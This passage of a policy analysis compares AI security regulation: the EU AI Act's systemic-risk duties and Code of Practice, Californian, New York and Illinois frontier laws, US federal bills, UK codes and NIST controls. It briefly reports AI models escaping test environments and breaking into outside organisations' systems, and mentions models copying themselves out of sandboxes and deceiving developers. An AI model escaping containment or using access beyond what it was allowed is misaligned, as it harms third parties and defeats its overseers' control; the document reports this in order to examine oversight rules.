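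The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as systemic-risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the number of registered users. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation. These routes in and out matter to the case for tiers because they let officials correct for a threshold that picks the wrong models, although whether 10^25 is a good starting point is a separate argument.

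Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier. The developer must evaluate the model, including by red teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty is the Act's main protection against weight theft. It covers the data centre as well as the software, since a thief may find it easier to bribe a technician than to defeat encryption.

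The Act's second security duty, in Article 15, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, regardless of the model's capability. Providers must make these systems resistant to attack, with measures against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs where appropriate. If the furniture shop buys a tool that ranks job applications, Article 15 will apply to the tool's supplier, even if the model inside is small. It will not apply if the same supplier provides a frontier model to answer questions about sofas. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

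For now, the Act mostly requires the shop's chatbot to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. Retraining a model on old emails would not change the shop's duties under the Act much. The UK Code would treat the shop as a developer for doing so, but the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

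### What "adequate" protection means in the Code of Practice

"Adequate" in Article 55 is no more precise than "proportionate" in the UK Code. To clarify the requirement, the EU produced a Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and finished in July 2025, after nine months. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the upper tier.

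Its sixth commitment requires signatories to protect their models so that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Signatories must therefore consider the harm to everyone else, while the UK Code leaves open whether laboratories must do so.

The signatory first writes a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who are not states, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. Expected capabilities matter because strong defences take a long time to build. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

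The March 2025 draft was stricter. It would have required signatories to reach at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and to aim for SL4 or SL5 where particular risks justified it. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers may compare themselves with. It still names roughly the SL3 attackers, criminals and insiders, but it does not specify the criminals' numbers or funding, so a laboratory could plan for a small, poorly funded group. Developers need to plan for foreign intelligence services, the reason many people wanted a tier, only if they expect attacks from them. A frontier laboratory would have trouble defending a decision to leave them out, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by naming them.

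An appendix lists the measures in five groups. Each pairs an objective with a method, and a signatory may use another method if it achieves the same objective.

The first group is basic hygiene: multi-factor authentication, email filters against phishing, rules on portable drives, and regular updates. The shop could manage some of this, and a universal floor would include similar requirements. The appendix is more demanding about unreleased weights. The developer must keep a register of every device that stores them, raise an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device, and encrypt them in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security. It may decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its data when the power goes off. Where appropriate, it should also use confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data while a chip processes it.

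The third group covers the software and people that use the weights. Signatories must recheck who has access at least every six months and limit how much information an interface can send out. The fourth group concerns insiders. It includes background checks on people who could reach the weights and, less conventionally, treats the model itself as a possible insider. Signatories must keep models in sandboxes, where they can run code without reaching other systems, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. They must also check training data for tampering. The last group requires signatories to show that their defences work, through outside reviews, red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and a security team that responds to alerts.

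All of this is much more specific than the UK Code's requirement of "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. A bigger difference may be that officials review the developer's choices. Before selling a model, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its Security Goal, listing its defences, and justifying any departure from the listed methods. The Office normally receives the report without redactions by the release date, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials can question a goal they think is too modest, whereas the UK Code would not require a laboratory to tell anybody that it had chosen the same goal.

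The commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since guarding a model is pointless if a thief can get a better one free. As developers publish stronger open models, last year's frontier model can become exempt even though it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The commitment does not specify how to compare two models, which could be difficult. A closed model might be worse than an open one at programming and most other things but better at biology, the ability a thief may want most.

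Small developers get some help, but not on security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the principle that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply where that is proportionate. They may write less detailed reports, give oversight duties to one board member rather than a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. The security commitment contains no such relief, so a start-up with 40 staff and a model in the upper tier has to protect its weights as an established company would, though it can phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. This follows from the argument for tiers, because a model is no less attractive to thieves when a small company trained it. But if small firms start to reach the upper tier, the claim that tiers spare them becomes weaker.

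The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and the 12 developers in Epoch AI's June 2025 count fit that assumption. But the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or create a quick way to contest the presumption.

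Most of the companies concerned accepted the Code. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office some other adequate means of complying.

### Enforcement since August 2026

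The upper tier's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which are still its first choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's help page for the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets the rules for running model evaluations and fine proceedings, entered into force on 10 August.

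The Office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, summarised the security questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They cover how laboratories prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and how they protect their buildings and equipment. A company that fails to answer can expect a second request, and then a fine.

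Two incidents from the summer explain the mention of AI. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Virkkunen later said the requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify, according to *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026).

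The Commission is investigating both laboratories over the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the same report. One question is whether the laboratories run their models in environments the models cannot escape, which is very close to the sandboxing measure in the Code.

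This is a demanding test for the upper tier, and the AI Office's staff may be stretched. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit and warned that its existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow frontier developments. Judging whether a laboratory's defences would stop a criminal syndicate takes people who could do the same job at a laboratory for much higher pay. The Scientific Panel can supply some of that expertise, and the European Commission convened it on 9 October for a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

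The legal problem may be harder to solve than the staffing. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The Commission can reasonably reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that a test in which a model attacks a real company is arguably no longer a laboratory test. Signatories to the Code are also expected to protect models throughout their life, including before release, but the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend its scope. If the lawyers are right, a laboratory could train the most capable model in the world, keep it for its own staff, and have no duty under Article 55 to secure it, even though a thief could copy the weights as soon as they exist.

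## American frontier laws: duties for a few large developers

A laboratory that uses its most capable model only internally may fall outside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would still cover it. These laws apply to a company as soon as it starts a training run that will pass 10^26 operations, and some of the duties concern models used only inside the company. In most other respects the state laws are less demanding than the EU's. None sets a standard that a laboratory's defences must meet. The largest developers must publish a description of how they protect their unreleased weights and then follow it.

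### The case for covering only a few companies

Only a very capable model could cause the catastrophes that these laws are meant to prevent, and few companies can afford to train one. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, made this argument for a similar federal bill in July 2026. He said it would cover only "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

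California's legislators wrote the same reasoning into their act, SB 53. In their findings, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), they expressed concern about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

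Sparing start-ups matters because much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large companies. Suppose writing a safety framework, assessing risks and filing summaries takes ten people who cost $300,000 each. That $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 30% for one that earns $10 million. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Franklin's office presented the federal bill as a way to let start-ups compete without unnecessary regulation.

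Supporters also prefer disclosure to detailed rules because they expect such rules to go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A company can rewrite its own framework in weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more to amend a statute.

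*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi, et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and officials then check the claims.

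This argument works well for dangerous-capability tests, which researchers are still inventing, but less well for security. Encryption, multi-factor authentication and strict limits on who can copy a file were good practice long before anyone trained a frontier model, and will probably remain so for years. A legislature could have required them with little risk that the requirements would soon be outdated. The EU's Code of Practice listed such measures and stayed flexible by letting companies substitute others that achieve the same objective.

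Some groups that favour regulation thought from the beginning that disclosure was not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" and notes that several companies had said in 2025 that their models posed updated risks of enabling biological threats.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A laboratory that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so it is a frontier developer. Counting the later training makes sense because laboratories now do a good deal of it.

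A furniture shop that retrains another company's frontier model on old customer emails is not covered by the law, because a frontier developer is a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. This definition also seems to leave a gap. Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is above the threshold, but neither company has used enough operations to be a frontier developer, so as the definitions read, nobody has any duties for the resulting model.

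A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a young laboratory controlled by a big company counts as large even if it has sold nothing.

### What each group must do

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees in charge of those risks for warning the authorities.

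Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including their capability thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and the risks of using their own models internally. Their transparency report for a new model must summarise the risk assessments and the results. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

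The penalties apply only to large developers. The attorney general can sue one for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. Since a large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, the maximum for one violation is under 0.2% of its revenue. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $15 million on revenue of $500 million.

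The chapter that imposes duties on smaller frontier developers does not subject them to civil penalties. If such a developer hides an incident, the attorney general would need to use another law against it. An employee who is punished for reporting a danger can sue and recover legal fees, but that remedy protects the employee rather than punishing the developer for hiding the incident.

### A duty to publish, and a duty to keep one's word

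Security is one of the ten framework topics in SB 53. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must describe how it stops people inside or outside the company from altering or moving unreleased weights without permission. This usefully covers dishonest employees as well as intruders. But for security, the Act requires only a description and does not specify which practices are good enough. The EU's Article 55, by contrast, requires "adequate" protection, and officials can challenge a company that falls short.

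The Act still requires more than publication. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal obligation once the company includes it in the framework. For example, if the framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights and managers suspend that rule for a month to meet a launch date, the company has broken the law.

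This discourages companies from publishing specific commitments, since their lawyers will notice that more detail creates more ways to be liable. Another laboratory might state only that it protects its weights with industry-standard controls. It could have the same two-person rule in practice and drop it without violating anything it had published.

The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. Uniform minimum requirements therefore have a small place in the American laws, since a company could cite the European standard EN 304 223 in its framework. Under the Act, it could also cite a different standard instead.

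Companies may also redact whatever they need to protect their trade secrets, their cyber security, public safety or national security, and this limits disclosure about security more than about any other topic. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, where they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help anyone planning to get past them, so companies often have good reason to remove the details a reader would need to judge those defences. Test results can inform outsiders with little risk, but a security plan is risky to publish unless it is vague. The EU avoids much of this problem by having companies send their reports to the AI Office, normally without redactions.

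### How California's law became narrower

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, keep the ability to shut them down quickly, and undergo yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to make transparency the focus of SB 53.

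Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Assembly amended it on 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed it. Before passing the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

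Under the lower revenue threshold, a developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had the duties of a large developer. The final Act raised the threshold, so this developer must publish a contact address and a list of supported languages but need not explain how it protects its model's weights. Those weights would be just as useful to a thief as the same weights held by a richer company.

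Dropping the audits had a wider effect because it removed the main way to check the companies the law still covered. Even so, the law mattered well beyond California, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted as one of the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a broader bill of its own. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments on 27 March 2026 replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act left out the independent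 audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and cut the fines.

New York's law does not copy California's exactly. In New York, a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law uses only the word "approaches". A New York official could use that wording to object to a framework that only mentions industry-standard controls. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The text published by the New York State Senate also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

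The regulator is the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already enforces a detailed cyber security regulation for them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules under the amended act as broad. Of the bodies that will administer these laws, the department may be the best placed to turn a duty to describe security into a firmer requirement. It is unclear whether it will try, and whether a court would let it go beyond disclosure.

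Illinois kept the audit requirement in its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an independent yearly audit of large frontier developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that many of the act's substantive duties begin only in 2028. These include the framework requirement, so Illinois will not require developers to describe how they secure model weights until then.

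| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of unreleased weights | Describe the approach and follow it | Describe it in detail and follow it | Describe the approach and follow it, from January 2028 |
| Security standard in the act | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
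| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Filing with the state to operate | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a share of costs |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted framework, though the developer may forbid notes and copies or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

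Such an audit could well catch the laboratory that suspended its two-person rule. It would do less about a laboratory that had promised very little, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the act and its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so a demanding auditor has some room to comment on weak defences. A company that received such a comment would face questions, but it would not have broken any security standard, because Illinois does not have one.

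### SB 53 after a year

The legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks described security measures before any state required it. SB 53 changed the legal weight of these documents. It also bound companies that might otherwise have published less or quietly withdrawn what they had published, since a large developer must now justify any material change within 30 days.

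The state has limited means of checking whether companies follow their frameworks. Anyone can compare a company's framework with its public conduct, but very little of weight security is visible to the public. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries about internal use, which the companies write themselves. The Act gives officials no right to inspect a data centre or routinely read the unredacted framework, although the attorney general could seek documents in a lawsuit.

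Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information. SB 53 bars a company from retaliating against staff who tell the attorney general that it is breaking its framework, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A data centre technician who sees weights on an unapproved drive would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

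The state learns less from incident reports than it could because its definition of an incident, like those in the other two states, leaves out thefts of weights that injure nobody. The summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would probably not have qualified either. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the rule about models that deceive their developers excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

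Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step, and argue that California must now improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They say several basic decisions remain open, including which companies the approach should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. This is a sympathetic assessment by people close to the policy. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report behind "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their list of what is missing is more persuasive because they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the law's faults.

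From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Until then outsiders cannot easily learn how many reports it has received, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers.

### California reconsiders

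Without waiting for those reports, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend stronger rules, and they delivered their proposals two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

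California adopted disclosure partly because rules would become outdated too quickly, but it is now considering rules. The governor's office justifies the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This is at least consistent with the argument for SB 53, which was to collect evidence first and legislate later. However, most of this evidence seems to have come from company announcements and the press rather than the Act's reporting system.

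The phrase "all AI companies" could eventually matter to the software company that supplies the furniture shop. If legislators took it literally, California would have something like a compulsory minimum standard for every AI company. But they may well apply it only to developers near the frontier, because the rest of the plan deals with powerful models and catastrophic harm.

California has passed two laws to prepare for outside checks, but neither requires a developer to undergo one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved independent verification organisations. Moses explains that if someone sued a company over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 would be relevant to the company's liability but would not settle it. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, which will not start until 2029.

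Compulsory checks need another statute. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January. To make one take effect sooner, legislators would probably need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

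### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have mostly targeted the same narrow group of companies. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties. The House sent it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

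The bill would sort frontier developers into tiers by size. Their duties would include publishing model cards (short descriptions of a model) and risk-management frameworks, as well as independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. A company in a higher tier would also have to do nearly everything the lower tiers require, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). No tier covers ordinary businesses, so the furniture shop and its supplier would have no duties unless the supplier began training frontier models.

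Enforcement would be much tougher than in the states. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for a month, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a frontier developer's activities when a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report each year on the market for independent verifiers and whether they are independent of the AI industry. Concern about their independence is reasonable because few people outside the laboratories can judge a frontier laboratory's defences.

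The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law to the catastrophic risks it covers, which won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that it adds catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement and makes the federal rules "a federal floor". The phrase describes how federal law relates to state law, not a minimum for every AI developer.

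Other members have narrower or newer proposals. One introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a SAFE AI Act in November, on the same day as Trahan's revision.

Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Hashim and colleagues still thought the revised FRONTIER Act might have a chance, though they expected the states to act fastest.

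## Using both, or relying on existing cyber security law

Governments can ask everyone who builds or uses AI to take basic precautions and also impose stronger duties on the few companies that train frontier models. The two sets of duties deal with different attackers. Having both would add little burden for a frontier company, because the higher RAND security levels build on the ordinary good practice in the lower ones.

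Other people accept that AI systems need protecting but doubt that most of them need their own rules. They would apply existing cyber security law and standards first, and write AI-specific rules only where someone has shown a gap. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the minimum requirements need to mention AI at all.

### Britain's layers of voluntary codes

The UK government designed its AI Code as an addendum to a more general code for software, in what it calls a modular approach. Cyber Essentials is the base layer, a government-backed scheme of five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates, for organisations of every kind. The Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, adds 14 principles for companies that sell software, and the AI Code adds precautions specific to AI. The furniture shop would follow Cyber Essentials and the deployer's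 part of the AI Code. Its software supplier and the laboratory would follow all three.

However, when both codes were still drafts, techUK (2024) told the government that the overlap between secure AI and secure software is "total", because creating and deploying AI is creating and deploying software. It thought the software code should therefore be a subset of the AI Code, but found the two drafts almost completely different in structure. The shop's supplier could therefore test a chatbot once but have to write up the test three times, for the software code, the AI Code and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard that larger customers often demand. One techUK member suggested mapping the AI Code's actions to existing frameworks, which would remove some of that work.

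A mapping would still leave the UK with several sets of minimum requirements and no capability tier. All three codes are voluntary, and the binding rules the government has promised for frontier developers do not exist yet. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. They include the lack of legal powers to get access to models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reports, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

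### The EU's product law beneath the AI Act

The EU has both, and its minimum requirements are compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets them for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. A smart doorbell, a word processor and a chatbot app all count, whatever AI model they use. The Act leaves out products with their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices, and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

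Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and design it to address them. They may not sell it with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must give it secure default settings, protect it from unauthorised access and leave attackers as few ways in as possible. After the sale they must keep track of its software components, fix flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but more sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

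The duties take effect in two main stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The design and update requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act relies mainly on these general requirements for AI. Its recitals mention data poisoning and adversarial attacks as risks that makers of high-risk AI systems should assess. Under Article 12, if a high-risk AI system is also a covered product, meeting the Act's requirements counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration shows the necessary level of protection. A company that sells installable software for ranking job applicants can therefore do its security work once for both laws. This is roughly what techUK wanted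 between the two British codes. No equivalent exists for Article 55 of the AI Act, so a frontier laboratory cannot use its product compliance to prove that it protects its weights adequately.

Whether the law helps the furniture shop may depend on how the software company delivers the chatbot. If the shop installs it as a plug-in for its website, it is a product and the supplier has to keep it secure. If the supplier runs it on its own servers and the website merely links to it, it is probably a service. The Act covers remote processing only where the manufacturer is responsible for it and a product cannot work without it. Hosted services mostly come under another EU law, the NIS2 directive on network security, which generally leaves out small firms, so a small company that sells hosted chatbots could fall outside both laws.

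Either way, the shop has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act because it only uses the chatbot. The owner could connect a compliant chatbot to every order record and let it issue refunds. Under the voluntary UK Code, deployers should restrict those permissions, so in this respect the Code covers more than the binding EU Act.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the laboratory is covered as a manufacturer when it sells a phone app, and so are the servers that the app needs. It is probably not covered when it sells the same model to other companies through an API. The Act is also meant to protect the people who use a product, so it would largely not cover the theft of a model's weights if the app were unaffected. Article 55 of the AI Act covers that theft for models in the upper tier. A closed model just below the threshold, available only through an API, may have no specific protection for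 its weights under either act.

Some of the duplication is in reporting. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in the laboratory's app and read Europeans' conversations. The laboratory must send a first warning to a national cyber response team and the EU's cyber security agency within 24 hours, and usually must tell a data protection authority within 72. If the breach is also a serious incident under Article 55, the laboratory must report it to the AI Office too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report, which would reduce the paperwork but would not align the definitions.

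### The case for starting with existing standards

Most members who contributed to techUK's response to the 2024 consultation saw no need for a new national AI code. They wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards and then identify where AI needed more. The response named ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and the secure software framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The publishers of both can add AI-specific risks and controls through ordinary revisions.

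Part of the members' complaint was that much of the draft Code repeated good practice for any software, and they thought some of the rest had little to do with security. One member asked how a usage policy would improve cyber security, citing the provision on making users aware of prohibited uses. The response also argued that Britain was short of people with the right skills, and that a separate national code would spread them more thinly. Another member doubted that the United States or China would accept a standard from a European body, and suggested that Britain work directly with NIST instead.

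techUK does not say how many of its more than 1,000 members contributed. Technology companies also have an obvious interest in having fewer rules, although these said they already did more than many of the proposals asked. And the association broadly supported the Code's principles. Its objection was to putting them in a new document, and to calling that document a code when it contained requirements. It was also impatient with the route the government had chosen, which by its count took about eight years to turn voluntary guidance on consumer devices into law.

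Existing law covers much of the shop's problem. If a stranger tricks the chatbot into revealing customers' addresses, the shop has had a personal data breach, just as it would if an employee had emailed the list to the wrong person. British data protection law requires appropriate security, and the shop would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The AI Code adds practical advice on preventing the breach, which could just as well appear in the regulator's guidance. Existing standards help the shop less, since a business with twelve staff is unlikely to seek ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

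The laboratory is a harder case for this position. Data protection law covers its customers' conversations but generally not its weights. Trade secret law lets it sue a thief, usually only if it took reasonable steps to keep the secret. A laboratory with poor defences might lose that lawsuit, but it would owe nothing to anyone the thief then harmed with the model. techUK's members proposed adding rules where there is a demonstrated gap. That test seems to support a special duty for frontier weights, even if it counts against a separate code for everyone else.

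### How the United States extends NIST's controls

The United States has gone furthest in adapting general standards to AI. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays for AI. An overlay selects the controls relevant to a particular situation and explains how to apply them. For example, the catalogue has long had a control on least privilege, and an overlay for AI agents can explain what that means when the program decides for itself which tools to use. NIST planned overlays for organisations that use generative AI, for those that run one or several agents, and for AI developers.

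A second project, the "Cyber AI Profile", applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk that companies around the world use. NIST's preliminary draft of the profile, published in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The overlays and the profile were still in development at the start of 2026.

The most recent addition addresses "rogue" AI agents, which older standards did not anticipate. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies, CISA and the NSA, listed ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Ordinary incident plans assume that the intruder is a person or a person's software, so they are a poor fit for agents that act outside their instructions.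 Publishing extra practices for these agents is an example of the "add only where there is a gap" approach.

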